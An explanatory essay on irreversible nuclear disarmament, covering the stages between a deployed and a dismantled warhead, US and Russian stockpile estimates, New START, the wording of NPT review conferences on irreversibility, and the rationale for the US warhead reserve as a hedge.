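# Irreversible disarmament and reserve stockpiles: nuclear warheads and the analogy with AI chips

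## What stages lie between a deployed warhead and no warhead?

Nuclear disarmament means reducing and eventually eliminating nuclear weapons. Since 2000, the parties to the main treaty on disarmament have accepted that it should be irreversible, meaning that a cut should be impossible to undo, or at least slow, costly and visible to undo. Over the same years, the United States and Russia took many warheads off their missiles and bombers but stored a good share of them intact, so they could be put back.

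Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), signed in 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to seek them and to accept international safeguards on their nuclear activities. *Arsenal and Missile Types*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises the duty of the states that had them, under Article VI, as negotiating in good faith toward a halt to the arms race and the complete elimination of nuclear weapons. Article VI sets no numbers or dates and doesn't specify what should happen to a warhead once it leaves service. A government can therefore call quite different things a reduction, from moving a warhead to a nearby bunker to melting its core.

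### The parts of a warhead

A modern warhead explodes in two stages. The first stage has a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by conventional high explosive. The explosive squeezes the pit until the plutonium can sustain a runaway chain reaction. A small reservoir supplies tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reveals Nuclear Force Plan, Arsenal Levels* describes as a limited-life gas that boosts the yield. The energy of the first explosion sets off the second stage, or secondary, which contains uranium and fusion fuel.

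A warhead's parts age at very different speeds. Tritium decays, and batteries and neutron generators wear out, so technicians replace them on a schedule. Pits and secondaries last for decades. The parts that technicians routinely replace are therefore easy to remove and put back, but a country struggles to make new pits.

Many long-range missiles can carry several warheads and release them one after another toward separate targets, but a military does not have to fill every place. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the American Trident submarine missile, which has room for eight warheads, carries four or five on average. Every American land-based missile carries one, although half of them could carry up to three. The table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists Russia's heavy SS-18 missile with room for ten warheads and an estimated five aboard. Removing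 warheads from such a missile is called downloading, and putting them back is called uploading. Stored warheads are militarily useful because they can be loaded into the empty places on these missiles.

### The stages in order

A **deployed** warhead sits on a missile or at a bomber base. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 of the world's warheads are on missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. Crews could launch these within minutes. Neither Russia nor the United States normally keeps bomber weapons on the aircraft, but many analysts count those in bunkers at the base as deployed because ground crews could load them quickly. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that arming Russia's bombers would take hours or days.

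**Stored ready for use.** The next step down is a complete warhead, with working tritium, in a depot. *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official handbook, calls these warheads the active hedge. A hedge is weapons or capacity that a state keeps in reserve against a technical failure or a worse political situation. Reversing this stage takes weeks to years. The Pentagon's 2001 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), said "weeks, months and years". Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, gives the same range, with weeks for bombers, months for submarines and years for land-based missiles. The times differ mainly because of the delivery vehicles (the missiles and bombers), since the warhead is the same sort of object in each case. Knox's figures are for a whole fleet, and the first few warheads would be back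 in deployment much sooner.

**Stored without fresh tritium.** The Department of Defense calls these warheads inactive. It removes their tritium as soon as practical and may leave other short-lived parts unreplaced until someone decides to reactivate the weapon. Inactive hedge warheads receive the same upgrades as the rest of the force, but inactive reserve warheads, which the department keeps as a long-term answer to technical failures, are exempt. The handbook refers to "prescribed activation timelines" for the hedge but gives no figures. A fair guess is that reactivating a hedge warhead would take months, since Navy and Air Force technicians already replace tritium and other short-lived parts routinely at military sites. Reactivating a reserve warhead could take years if it first needed a refurbishment it had skipped.

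A **retired** warhead has left the military stockpile and is waiting to be dismantled. It may be physically unchanged at first, but it loses its place in the maintenance schedule, so returning it to service would probably take between months and a few years, and longer the more years it has spent in the queue. This estimate is inferred from the hardware and is not an official figure. British practice suggests that retirement need not be final. In 2010 the British government said it would cut its stockpile to no more than 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised the ceiling to 260. Kristensen and Korda think Britain will probably bring back into its stockpile some retired warheads that it never dismantled.

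Warheads can also wait many years to be dismantled. The United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year on average in the 1990s and 69 in 2023, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). Dismantling all 400 warheads of one type, the W84, took about 15 years. At the 2023 pace, dismantling the roughly 1,342 American warheads now in the queue would take about nineteen years. Kristensen and Korda's yearly estimates show the queue shrinking faster, by about 135 warheads between January 2025 and January 2026, though only the 69 is an official count. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Russia dismantles 50 to 200 warheads a year, which would clear its present queue in five to twenty years.

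**Dismantled, with the pit kept.** Dismantlement means taking a warhead apart so that its nuclear components are separate from its explosives. The Department of Defense's *Glossary* (2020) gives its purpose as "physical elimination of the nuclear warhead", but lists disposal, reuse in another warhead, and a strategic reserve as possible destinations for the parts, including the nuclear materials. The United States has mostly kept the parts. According to Kristensen and Korda, nearly 20,000 pits are stored at the Pantex Plant in Texas and perhaps 4,000 secondaries at the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. That is about four stored pits for every intact American warhead.

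Reversal at this stage takes years and depends on the assembly line and the supply of every component other than the pit, including explosives, electronics, casings and tritium reservoirs. The United States routinely reassembles warheads. Pantex takes apart a sample each year for inspection and puts many of them back together for return to the stockpile, and the new B61-12 and B61-13 bombs use modified nuclear packages from older B61 models. It is unclear how many warheads Pantex could assemble in a year if it had to work at scale, since it handles all US warhead assembly and disassembly.

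**Material converted.** Disposition turns weapon plutonium or uranium into a form that is hard to use in weapons again. States usually dilute highly enriched uranium with less enriched material until its enrichment falls below 20 percent, the upper limit for low-enriched uranium. To get weapon material again, a state would have to re-enrich the uranium, or make new plutonium in reactors and separate it chemically. A reasonable guess is that this would take a decade for a state that had converted all its material and had no working plants for making more. A state that converts only a surplus and keeps thousands of pits loses hardly any of its ability to rearm.

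**Production plants closed.** The United States provides a real example of this stage. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made American pits, stopped production in 1989, and President George H.W. Bush ended the manufacture of new warheads in 1991. In 2002 John Gordon, then head of the agency that builds American warheads, told a Senate panel that "we cannot build and certify plutonium 'pits'", according to *The Responsive Force* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. He aimed to begin initial production of new components within about three years. In 2015 Congress ordered a capacity of 80 pits a year by 2030, and Knox writes that leading officials now admit they will miss that date. There are gaps beyond pits, and Scheber (2025) wants the government to speed up replacement plants for uranium and lithium parts and a facility for handling tritium.

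The best-documented attempt to reopen a closed weapon production line has already taken well over a decade. But for most of that time the United States had thousands of spare pits and no pressing need for new ones, so a frightened government with money to spend might go faster. The figure also doesn't apply to Russia. Knox cites a 2019 American assessment that Russian industry could process thousands of warheads a year, though the war in Ukraine may have reduced that capacity.

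The stages can also come in a different order. The United States closed its pit plant first and kept the pits. The closure became one reason to keep stored warheads, because the country could not replace the ones it dismantled.

### How many warheads are at each stage

Governments publish little of this information, so the standard figures come from the Nuclear Notebook, a column that researchers at the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. These are its estimates for early 2026.

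| | United States, February 2026 | Russia, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed | 1,770 | 1,796 |
| In reserve | 1,930 | 2,604 |
| Military stockpile (deployed plus reserve) | 3,700 | 4,400 |
| Retired, awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | 1,020 |
| All intact warheads | 5,042 | 5,420 |

Russia and the United States each deploy only about a third of their intact warheads. Russia's reserve includes about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range weapons and are all normally kept in storage. Its reserve for long-range missiles and bombers is about 810 warheads, less than half the American figure of about 1,830. Several hundred warheads in the American reserve are due for retirement before 2030.

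The American figures are more reliable than the Russian ones. The US government's most recently released count was 3,748 stockpiled warheads in September 2023, 40 more than the Notebook had estimated. Russia releases no similar count. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command put the Russian stockpile at approximately 4,600 warheads, with 2,600 for long-range forces and "up to 2,000" for shorter-range ones. Kristensen and colleagues could match the long-range figure but not the total, so they raised their estimate of shorter-range warheads, though they say they have little confidence in it.

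### What New START counted

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit the two arsenals. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Russian officials then said Russia would keep to the central limits as long as the United States did. An American official rejected the offer and called New START a "bad deal".

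New START counted deployed warheads partly by convention. It counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and excluded weapons in bunkers at bomber bases. It also excluded the American bombs in Europe because they are non-strategic. The last official declarations, 1,549 warheads for Russia in September 2022 and 1,419 for the United States in March 2023, were therefore lower than the Notebook's estimates.

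New START set no limit on stored warheads. Kristensen, in *United States Discloses Size of Nuclear Weapons Stockpile*, pointed out in 2010 that the treaty required the two countries to remove weapons from delivery vehicles but not from the stockpile. A warhead moved from a submarine to a depot counted as a full reduction, the same as one dismantled at Pantex. The negotiators worried about breakout, a rapid build-up beyond the agreed limits, so they capped launchers and bombers at 800, including those not in use. This limited the number of places a stored warhead could go. Knox observes that the cap reduced but did not eliminate the opportunity to field the reserves at short notice.

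## What have states promised under the name of irreversibility?

In 2000, the United States, Russia and the other NPT parties agreed that irreversibility should apply to arms reductions. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, allowed both countries to meet its limits by moving intact warheads into storage. Neither had to admit to breaking a promise, because the NPT parties have never agreed what irreversibility means.

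### From surplus plutonium to a general principle

The principle grew out of dealings between Washington and Moscow. Late in the Cold War, American and Soviet negotiators wrote detailed procedures for eliminating missiles so that neither side could return them to service. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) trace what followed in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). In January 1994 Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin launched a programme to ensure "the transparency and irreversibility of the process of reduction of nuclear weapons". The programme dealt largely with fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium that make a nuclear explosion possible. The joint working group defined irreversibility narrowly, to mean that a government would not build new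 weapons from material it had declared surplus to its military needs.

In May 1995 the two presidents went further in a joint statement. They told their governments to negotiate regular exchanges of data on warhead and fissile material stockpiles, and to let each side monitor the other's stores of surplus material from dismantled weapons. The warhead figures would presumably have covered reserves as well as deployed weapons. Russia ended the group's work that autumn. According to Mayhew and colleagues, the effort collapsed over accounting for warhead stockpiles, because Russia considered its warhead depots even more sensitive than its stores of pits. The work on fissile material continued under other agreements. Clinton and Yeltsin took up warheads again at Helsinki in 1997, but their governments never concluded the treaty they outlined there.

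The NPT doesn't mention irreversibility. Its parties review it about every five years, and at the 2000 review conference they adopted 13 practical steps toward carrying out Article VI. Under the fifth step, the principle of irreversibility was "to apply to nuclear disarmament, nuclear and other related arms control and reduction measures". That is nearly the whole text of the step, and it doesn't specify any state, date or test of compliance. But it covers reductions on the way to disarmament, so it clearly applies to a treaty like New START.

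At the 2010 conference the parties adopted a 64-point action plan. In Action 2 they all "commit to apply the principles of irreversibility, verifiability and transparency" when carrying out their treaty obligations. This is firmer than the fifth step because it has a subject and a verb, and it also covers states without nuclear weapons. But it is arguably narrower, because a government could say that a particular cut was voluntary rather than a treaty obligation, and so Action 2 didn't apply.

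Action 17 is more concrete. It encourages states to support legally binding verification "to ensure the irreversible removal of fissile material" that each nuclear-weapon state has designated as no longer needed for military purposes. States keep warheads in reserve because they think they may still need them, so the plutonium in those warheads stays outside Action 17 until the owner chooses to designate it.

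Elsewhere in the plan, the nuclear-weapon states promised to work toward reducing and finally abolishing every kind of nuclear weapon, "deployed and non-deployed", which includes reserves. They set no deadline. A later United Nations paper from the NPT review process refers to this commitment.

*Irreversibility in the Context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a working paper by Norway and the United Kingdom (2021), reviews parties' national reports for signs that governments had acted on these words. Very few of the reports contain any detail on irreversibility. The main exception is France's, which describes the dismantling of the French test site in the Pacific and of the weapon-material plants at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, and puts the cost at €6 billion. The United States used the term twice in its 2015 report, once in connection with North Korea. Russia used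 it once, and added that further cuts would take account of "the strategic situation". Both countries described their programmes for disposing of weapon material at some length without calling them irreversible.

Norway and the United Kingdom also note that parties disagree about whether the 13 steps and the action plan are binding. Governments have demanded more of North Korea. In 2019, 70 countries endorsed a statement urging it to abandon all its nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles in a "complete, verifiable and irreversible" way.

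### The drafts of 2022 and 2026

Norway and Britain wanted the next review conference to make the principle more concrete. Britain was an odd sponsor, since it had raised the ceiling on its own stockpile earlier the same year. In *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, which came out of research the two governments funded, Ritchie (2023) acknowledges the suspicion that Britain was trying to look active instead of disarming. He calls this a valid criticism, but thinks some British officials take the commitment seriously and that the groundwork is useful anyway.

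The draft final document of the August 2022 conference included an acknowledgement that "further work is required to ensure the irreversibility of nuclear disarmament", as quoted in *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) by Wilton Park, a British conference centre that hosts discussions between officials and outside experts. The draft also called for the parties to build an understanding of how to apply irreversibility in reaching and keeping a world without nuclear weapons. The parties never adopted the draft because Russia objected, mainly to passages about Ukraine.

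A year later, Austria, Mexico, Norway and the United Kingdom made a joint statement at a preparatory meeting for the next conference. *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Wilton Park, 2024) reports that the four supported more dialogue toward a common understanding and said the main focus should be on what the nuclear-weapon states do to carry out their existing disarmament commitments. This shifted the emphasis from the 2022 draft's goal of a world free of nuclear weapons to present conduct, which a nuclear-weapon state was now agreeing to discuss. In 2024, a United Nations paper from the following preparatory session recorded the parties' view that past commitments, including those of 2000 and 2010, remained valid.

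The 2026 conference opened in New York less than three months after New START expired. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a first draft on 6 May. *NPT 2026 Draft Outcome Document* (2026), a comparison of the drafts, is the best available guide to the wording on irreversibility, but it is unsigned and unverified. According to this comparison, paragraph 49 reaffirmed the three principles of Action 2 and stressed "the importance of the nuclear-weapon States' application of these principles". Another paragraph called on Russia and the United States to start negotiating a successor to New START that would include non-deployed weapons, and so cover the reserves that New START did not.

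According to a second comparison in the same series, the draft of 17 May moved the reference to irreversibility from the numbered commitments to the parties' shared convictions in the preamble. Four days later Viet cut the text by about half. Hassan Elbahtimy, a scholar at King's College London who followed the negotiations, reports in *One Day To Go* (2026) that the numbered paragraphs fell from 93 to 45 and those in the preamble from 19 to 7. Every reference to New START disappeared. Elbahtimy thinks this removed a major point of friction for Washington, which regarded the old bilateral framework as no longer relevant.

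The fourth revision, CRP.2/Rev.4, appeared at midnight as the last day began. In *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the United Nations compared it with the first draft. Rev.4 kept references to Article VI, verification and the TPNW, the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It cut or weakened passages on several other subjects, including a successor to New START, the dismantling or conversion of plants that make fissile material, and moratoriums on producing it. Neither the UN account nor Elbahtimy's commentaries mention irreversibility among the passages kept or cut, so the sentence on it may have been lost when the preamble shrank or may have survived. Its survival would hardly matter, because the practical measures that would have given the word some content were already weakened or missing.

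The conference closed on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. At the end, the United States and Iran were openly disputing a paragraph on Iran's nuclear programme. Elbahtimy reports in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026) that Viet chose not to put the draft to a decision, so no delegation had to block it in public. Elbahtimy also found widespread indifference to the weakened text, even among the treaty's traditional supporters. The next review conference is in 2031, so the 2010 wording will stand for at least 21 years before the parties can replace it.

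### Four disagreements and one stored warhead

Suppose the US Navy takes a warhead off a Trident missile and stores it intact in a depot. Whether this honours the promises of 2000 and 2010 depends on how one defines irreversibility.

In ordinary speech, irreversibility is a yes-or-no condition. The *Oxford English Dictionary* defines the irreversible as what "cannot be undone, repealed, or annulled". Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) started from that meaning in *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, which the Swiss government commissioned from VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification. They rejected it for nuclear weapons because any state with the will, the resources and the knowledge can rearm. Few specialists now defend the yes-or-no meaning, though diplomats come close to it in their demands on North Korea. Under that meaning, putting a warhead in storage is not irreversible,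 and neither is mixing its plutonium into nuclear waste, because the owner could make more plutonium. Since no reduction would count as irreversible, the definition gives a government no reason to prefer one kind of reduction to another.

Cliff and colleagues proposed a scale of cost and difficulty in its place. They studied US-Russian arms control, the disabling of North Korean nuclear plants, Libya's renunciation of its weapons programmes and South Africa's dismantling of its small arsenal. They then applied the lessons to three invented countries with different nuclear industries. For a state that has dismantled all its warheads, they concluded, the difficulty of rearming depends above all on

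- the pits it has kept, and its other weapon-usable material
- its ability to make more material and shape it into pits
- its warhead assembly plants
- its delivery vehicles.

They acknowledged that none of their historical cases was a model. The work in North Korea, for example, was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

A later paper from the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, which Mayhew and colleagues summarise, assesses irreversibility by the cost, difficulty and time of rebuilding, and by the chance that others will notice. By the first three measures, storing a warhead in a depot is easy to reverse. The warhead already exists, its missile is still in service with an empty place for it, and reloading the submarine fleet would take only months. The chance that others will notice depends on outside monitoring, and New START's inspections have ended.

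Most experts now accept some version of the scale, but it doesn't define how much irreversibility is enough. The United States and Russia faced this problem under START I, the 1991 treaty that cut their long-range forces. The United States converted some nuclear bombers to conventional roles, which the treaty required it to do "to the satisfaction" of the other side. Russia continued to worry that the Americans could convert them back, given time and effort. The two countries never fully settled the matter, but START I worked well enough anyway.

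States also disagree about what has to be irreversible. Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish irreversible steps toward disarmament from the irreversibility of a world that has already disarmed, and point out that one need not lead to the other. The states of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, apply the standard of irreversibility to each step. In 2015 they wrote that lower deployments and alert levels "cannot substitute for irreversible cuts in, and the total elimination of, nuclear weapons". The Navy's warhead doesn't meet that standard, because a crew could undo everything that has been done to it.

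Cliff and colleagues chose to study the final state. The lowest position on their scale is a country that has dismantled all its warheads, so a country that still has some in storage isn't on the scale. They argue that while a country is still reducing its arsenal, reversal is mainly a matter of political will unless the country gives up its ability to make warheads and the material for them. They did favour writing dismantlement into future treaties, and noted that no US-Russian treaty had ever required a warhead to be dismantled. The five nuclear-weapon states seem to lean the same way. In a joint statement in 2010 they promised "concrete and credible steps towards irreversible disarmament", where "irreversible" describes the disarmament, not the steps towards it. This reading is the most comfortable one for a government with a reserve, since it doesn't yet require the government to do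 anything about its stored warheads.

Participants in the 2023 Wilton Park meeting tried to avoid the choice by treating irreversibility as a continuing process, in which short-term measures make sense as parts of a longer effort. This is sensible advice for campaigners and diplomats, but it doesn't settle whether a particular warhead in a depot counts as irreversibly disarmed.

People also disagree about what keeps a reduction from being reversed. The 1994 working group considered physical material, and VERTIC considered material and plants. The Swiss government commissioned a companion study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in which Ian Anthony examined political, social, legal and military factors. Anthony argued that irreversibility needs full transparency and intrusive verification. He cited treaties with strong inspections under which states destroyed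 chemical weapons and, in Europe, tanks and other heavy weapons. Cliff and colleagues were more wary of linking irreversibility to transparency and verification. Inspectors can detect rearmament and may deter it, but they can't stop a government that has decided to rearm.

Ritchie takes the social side furthest. His article is part of a project on irreversibility led by King's College London, and he draws on research into how large technical systems such as power grids grow and decline. In his account, a nuclear arsenal survives only because people keep funding it, training recruits, writing manuals and persuading politicians that it matters. Disarmament becomes hard to reverse as those efforts stop and the physical plant decays. He therefore looks at a state's intentions as well as its capacity. He tested whether the idea was plausible by applying it to the American weapons complex after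 the Cold War, when parts of the complex decayed. He admits the argument is speculative, since no established nuclear power has ever disarmed.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 supports his view that irreversibility depends on more than hardware. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspections stopped ten years after the destruction was complete, suspicions of cheating grew, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. The United States and Russia now plan to deploy new missiles of this kind.

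Whether moving the warhead to the depot counts as irreversible depends on which of these approaches is used and on the date. Physically, the move was always easy to reverse. Legally, New START's cap on deployed warheads limited how many the United States could reload until the treaty expired. Politically and socially, a maintained reserve is close to the opposite of what Ritchie describes, because looking after it requires technicians to keep their skills and budgets.

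The last disagreement is over timing. The Non-Aligned states and the four governments behind the 2023 statement want the nuclear-weapon states to apply irreversibility now. China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make irreversible cuts first, and the other nuclear-weapon states to join disarmament talks "when conditions are ripe". Norway and the United Kingdom take a middle position in their paper, which says states should apply irreversibility at the stages where it is practical and useful, but not insist on it at every stage. The United States and Russia would have to explain every warhead they keep in storage if the duty applies now, but if it begins only after disarmament, they may store warheads until then, and no one has set a limit on how long.

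In its 2010 review of nuclear policy, which Cliff and colleagues cite, the Obama administration wanted the United States to retain modern nuclear facilities and skilled weapon designers "even in a world with complete nuclear disarmament", as insurance against another state building nuclear weapons. The writer Jonathan Schell had earlier argued that the shared ability to rebuild weapons would itself deter cheating, because anyone who rearmed could expect others to follow. The US National Academy of Sciences warned that if states kept this ability, permitted weapons work would give cover to secret work, and several states might race to rearm at once in a crisis.

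### What the governments themselves think

Most of this debate has taken place among researchers, and nobody had systematically asked NPT parties what they meant by irreversibility. To find out, Mayhew and colleagues consulted governments and ran an anonymous survey of selected parties about nine activities on the way to disarmament. They also estimated how hard each activity would be for a state to reverse and for others to verify. The list begins with removing warheads and disabling their delivery vehicles, followed by monitoring stored warheads and pits. Later activities include destroying pits, stopping pit production and disposing of fissile material, and the last is destroying all plants that could enrich uranium to weapon grade or separate plutonium.

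The first activity requires verified disablement of the missile as well as removal of the warhead, and monitoring as well as storage. The American and Russian reserves mostly have neither disablement nor monitoring, because many of the missiles remain in service with room for more warheads and no foreign inspectors monitor the depots.

Mayhew and colleagues argue that confidence and feasibility conflict, because the measures that would make rearmament hardest are also the most intrusive and expensive. Governments will therefore probably settle for less than the maximum. The researchers expect any working definition to come from negotiating a particular treaty, and think experts can do little more than inform it. The survey was useful, but an anonymous poll of selected parties can't show which governments hold which view, and officials' answers don't commit their governments.

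### Is the word too vague to bind anyone?

Irma Arguello, in a 2023 collection of essays from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argued that irreversible disarmament is impossible without a clear and shared definition of the term. If the parties can't say what would breach Action 2, no one can show that a state has breached it. Johann Kellerman, writing for the 2023 Wilton Park meeting, questioned whether the search for a definition was drawing energy away from disarmament itself. John Gower and Christine Parthemore complained that the principle "restricts progress to what can be agreed by the P5", the five nuclear-weapon states. Their objection has some force, because a government that accepts only irreversible cuts may get no cuts at all, and warheads that could have gone into storage would stay on missiles.

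Tanya Ogilvie-White disagrees with the premise. In the same collection of essays, she called the principle "neither complicated nor ambiguous" and complained that people had turned it into a distant and abstract goal. On this view, governments understand what they promised and find the vagueness convenient. The behaviour of the nuclear-weapon states toward North Korea gives this view some support, since they seem to recognise reversible disarmament easily when another state proposes it.

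The usual reply to the critics is that treaties often work with undefined terms. Alice Spilman, another contributor, thought a single detailed vision was neither necessary nor possible, and that doing without one allowed flexibility. Participants at the 2023 Wilton Park meeting noted that the whole non-proliferation system relies on important concepts with no settled meaning. They conceded that governments have abused this ambiguity, but said it has also brought states into agreements they might otherwise have refused. Participants in the 2024 meeting still disagreed about whether they needed a definition.

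Mayhew and colleagues give the best example for the defence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, can stop tracking material once it is "practically irrecoverable". The phrase has no formal definition. Experts who met in 1989 could not agree on what "uneconomic to recover" would mean in practice, and two IAEA staff members who proposed technical criteria in 1991 conceded that universal criteria would be unrealistic. The agency has managed by judging individual cases.

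But the IAEA example works because an agency does the judging. START I gave a similar role to the other party, which had to be satisfied with each conversion. No one has that role for Action 2. The review conferences might have taken it on, but they decide by consensus, so any state under criticism can block a finding against itself. An agreed definition would help less than its advocates hope as long as no one can judge whether states have met it.

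In 2012 the New Agenda Coalition, a group of non-nuclear states that campaigns for disarmament, pointed out that the nuclear-weapon states' safeguards agreements are voluntary. A government can declare plutonium surplus, place it under IAEA inspection, and later take it back for weapons. The coalition argued that this gives no assurance of irreversible removal, and a second group of states made a similar argument the following year. The groups didn't need a definition of irreversibility to make this argument, but they had no body to take it to for a ruling.

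## Why does the United States keep warheads it does not deploy?

American policy documents describe stored warheads as a hedge rather than as disarmed, and a hedge works only if the country can redeploy the warheads. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, more than the 1,770 it deploys, and its governments have given two reasons for keeping them.

The United States keeps undeployed warheads to guard against technical and geopolitical risks. A fault in one type of warhead, or in the missile that carries it, could make hundreds of deployed weapons unreliable at once. Russia or China might also build up its forces, or relations might worsen unexpectedly, and a president might then want to put more warheads on missiles.

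The two reasons call for different numbers of stored warheads. The number needed for technical reasons depends on how many warheads of each type are on missiles, because those are the ones a fault would disable. It falls when the deployed force shrinks. The number needed for geopolitical reasons depends on how many warheads a government might want to redeploy. When a treaty lowers the deployed total, returning to the old total takes more stored warheads, so this number rises as the technical one falls. The empty places on missiles and bombers limit how many warheads can be added. Payne and Schneider (2025), in *Deterrence Requirements and Low-Cost Nuclear Upload Options*, argue for uploading and estimate that submarine missiles could go from about 960 warheads to 1,626 and land-based missiles from 400 to 1,000, an increase of 1,266. Any stored missile warheads beyond that could replace faulty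 ones but couldn't enlarge the force.

Warhead faults and foreign build-ups also differ in how quickly they require a response. A serious fault leaves a gap on the day engineers confirm it, so the replacements must be complete warheads of a type that already fits the missile. A foreign build-up usually gives more notice. China took several years to build its new missile silos, in view of commercial satellites, and a country with working factories could have built new warheads in response. Russia is the exception because it could start loading its own reserve warheads within weeks or months, and the United States could match that in time only with warheads it already had.

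### Faults in past warheads

American engineers have found serious faults in whole types of warhead. In the 1960s the W47, which armed the Navy's Polaris missiles, had a safety device that held a wire inside the hollow pit to prevent an accidental explosion. A motor was supposed to pull the wire out in flight. The wire grew brittle with age and could jam or break, and by some accounts most of the warheads in one version would have been duds. In the 1970s engineers found that the high explosive in the W68, the warhead of the later Poseidon missile, was breaking down. The United States had built more than 5,000 W68s. Technicians had to rebuild every one that stayed in service, and the work continued into the early 1980s.

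In a more recent case, officials told Congress in 2019 that a commercial capacitor costing about five dollars might not last the thirty years that new weapons require. Engineers had chosen this small electrical component for both the B61-12 bomb and an upgrade of the W88 submarine warhead, and replacing it delayed both by well over a year. Nobody had to withdraw a deployed weapon, but one part had affected two types at once. A hedge that relies on one type to replace another depends on this not happening.

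These cases show that the risk is real but not how large it is today. The W47 and W68 date from a period when laboratories designed new warheads quickly and factories could rebuild them by the thousand. The present types have been inspected for decades, but they are old, and the United States has not carried out an explosive test since 1992, so engineers would have to confirm a repair by other means. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* adds that much of the stockpile has aged without a full refurbishment, and that fixing a newly found problem can interrupt other work at the plants. A defect like the W68's is probably less likely now than in the 1970s, but would take longer to fix.

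### How many spares does one failure require?

Suppose a submarine force has 1,000 warheads at sea, 600 of type A and 400 of type B. Both types fit the same missile, and no factory can make more of either.

Suppose the Navy deploys 600 warheads of type A and 400 of type B. It needs 600 spare Bs in case type A fails and 400 spare As in case type B fails. It can't know in advance which will fail, so it keeps both sets, and the reserve comes to 1,000, the size of the deployed force. The reserve would be the same for any split between the types, because the country needs enough warheads of each type to fill all 1,000 places.

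Those 1,000 spares are useless if both types fail together, perhaps because they share a part. To cover that case, the Navy needs 1,000 warheads of a third type, C. If it wants to be safe against any two of the three types failing at once, it needs those 1,000 Cs in case A and B fail, 600 spare Bs in case A and C fail, and 400 spare As in case B and C fail, which doubles the reserve to 2,000.

Help from another part of the force has the opposite effect. Suppose bombers could replace 300 of the warheads lost in any failure at sea. The Navy would then need only 300 spare Bs and 100 spare As. With 300 stored bomber weapons, the reserve would total 700. The total falls because the same bomber weapons cover either failure, while a spare A is useful only if B fails.

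A factory also reduces the reserve needed, if the government can wait. Suppose the factory can make 80 warheads of the surviving type each year, and the government will accept a weaker force for three years. The factory then supplies 240 warheads, so the reserve needs only 360 Bs and 160 As, or 520 in all. If type A failed, the submarines would carry 760 working warheads at first and 1,000 again after three years.

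| Assumption | Spare As | Spare Bs | Other | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One type fails at a time | 400 | 600 | none | 1,000 |
| Any two of three types fail together | 400 | 600 | 1,000 Cs | 2,000 |
| Bombers cover 300 of any loss | 100 | 300 | 300 bomber weapons | 700 |
| Plant makes 80 a year, three-year wait | 160 | 360 | none | 520 |

The factory result is sensitive to delay. If the plant spent two of the three years getting started, it would deliver only 80 warheads and the reserve would go back up to 840. A plant of this size would also be little help in a disaster, because it would need twelve and a half years to replace all 1,000 warheads.

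The real Trident force fails even the easiest of these tests. The United States has roughly 1,500 W76 warheads for the missile and fewer than 400 of the more powerful W88. There are enough W76s to replace the W88 if it failed. But all the W88s together would fill well under half of the roughly 970 warhead places now in use at sea, so bombers and land-based missiles would have to make up the rest if the W76 failed. Spare submarine warheads would not help if the Trident missile itself failed, since they would have no missile to carry them.

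### The policy from 1994 to 2026

The hedge was originally geopolitical. In its 1994 Nuclear Posture Review, a general statement of nuclear policy, the Clinton administration adopted an approach that officials called "lead but hedge". The United States would lead in reducing nuclear arms but keep undeployed warheads, and enough missiles and bombers to carry them, in case reform in Russia failed.

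The Bush administration's 2001 review renamed the reserve the "responsive force", which Payne and Schneider describe as a hedge against an uncertain future. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 did not limit it. By 2008 the administration wanted to rely less, over time, on a store of old warheads and more on industry's ability to design and build them. The plan included a new design, the Reliable Replacement Warhead, which Congress declined to fund. Kristensen, in *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era "Lead and Hedge" Strategy*, complained that the policy paper published that year contained little leading and was mostly hedging.

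The Obama administration's 2010 review gave "technical or geopolitical surprise" as the reason for keeping undeployed warheads. It committed to putting a single warhead on each land-based missile but kept the ability to upload stored warheads, according to a summary by the Asan Institute, a South Korean research body. The review also said that if the country modernised its old nuclear facilities, it could "substantially reduce the number of nuclear weapons we retain as a hedge", in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2010). The public text did not specify the size of the reduction. That July General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, testified that the arsenal was "exactly what is needed" and that its undeployed part was sized for both technical failures and geopolitical change. His testimony appears in the Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later*.

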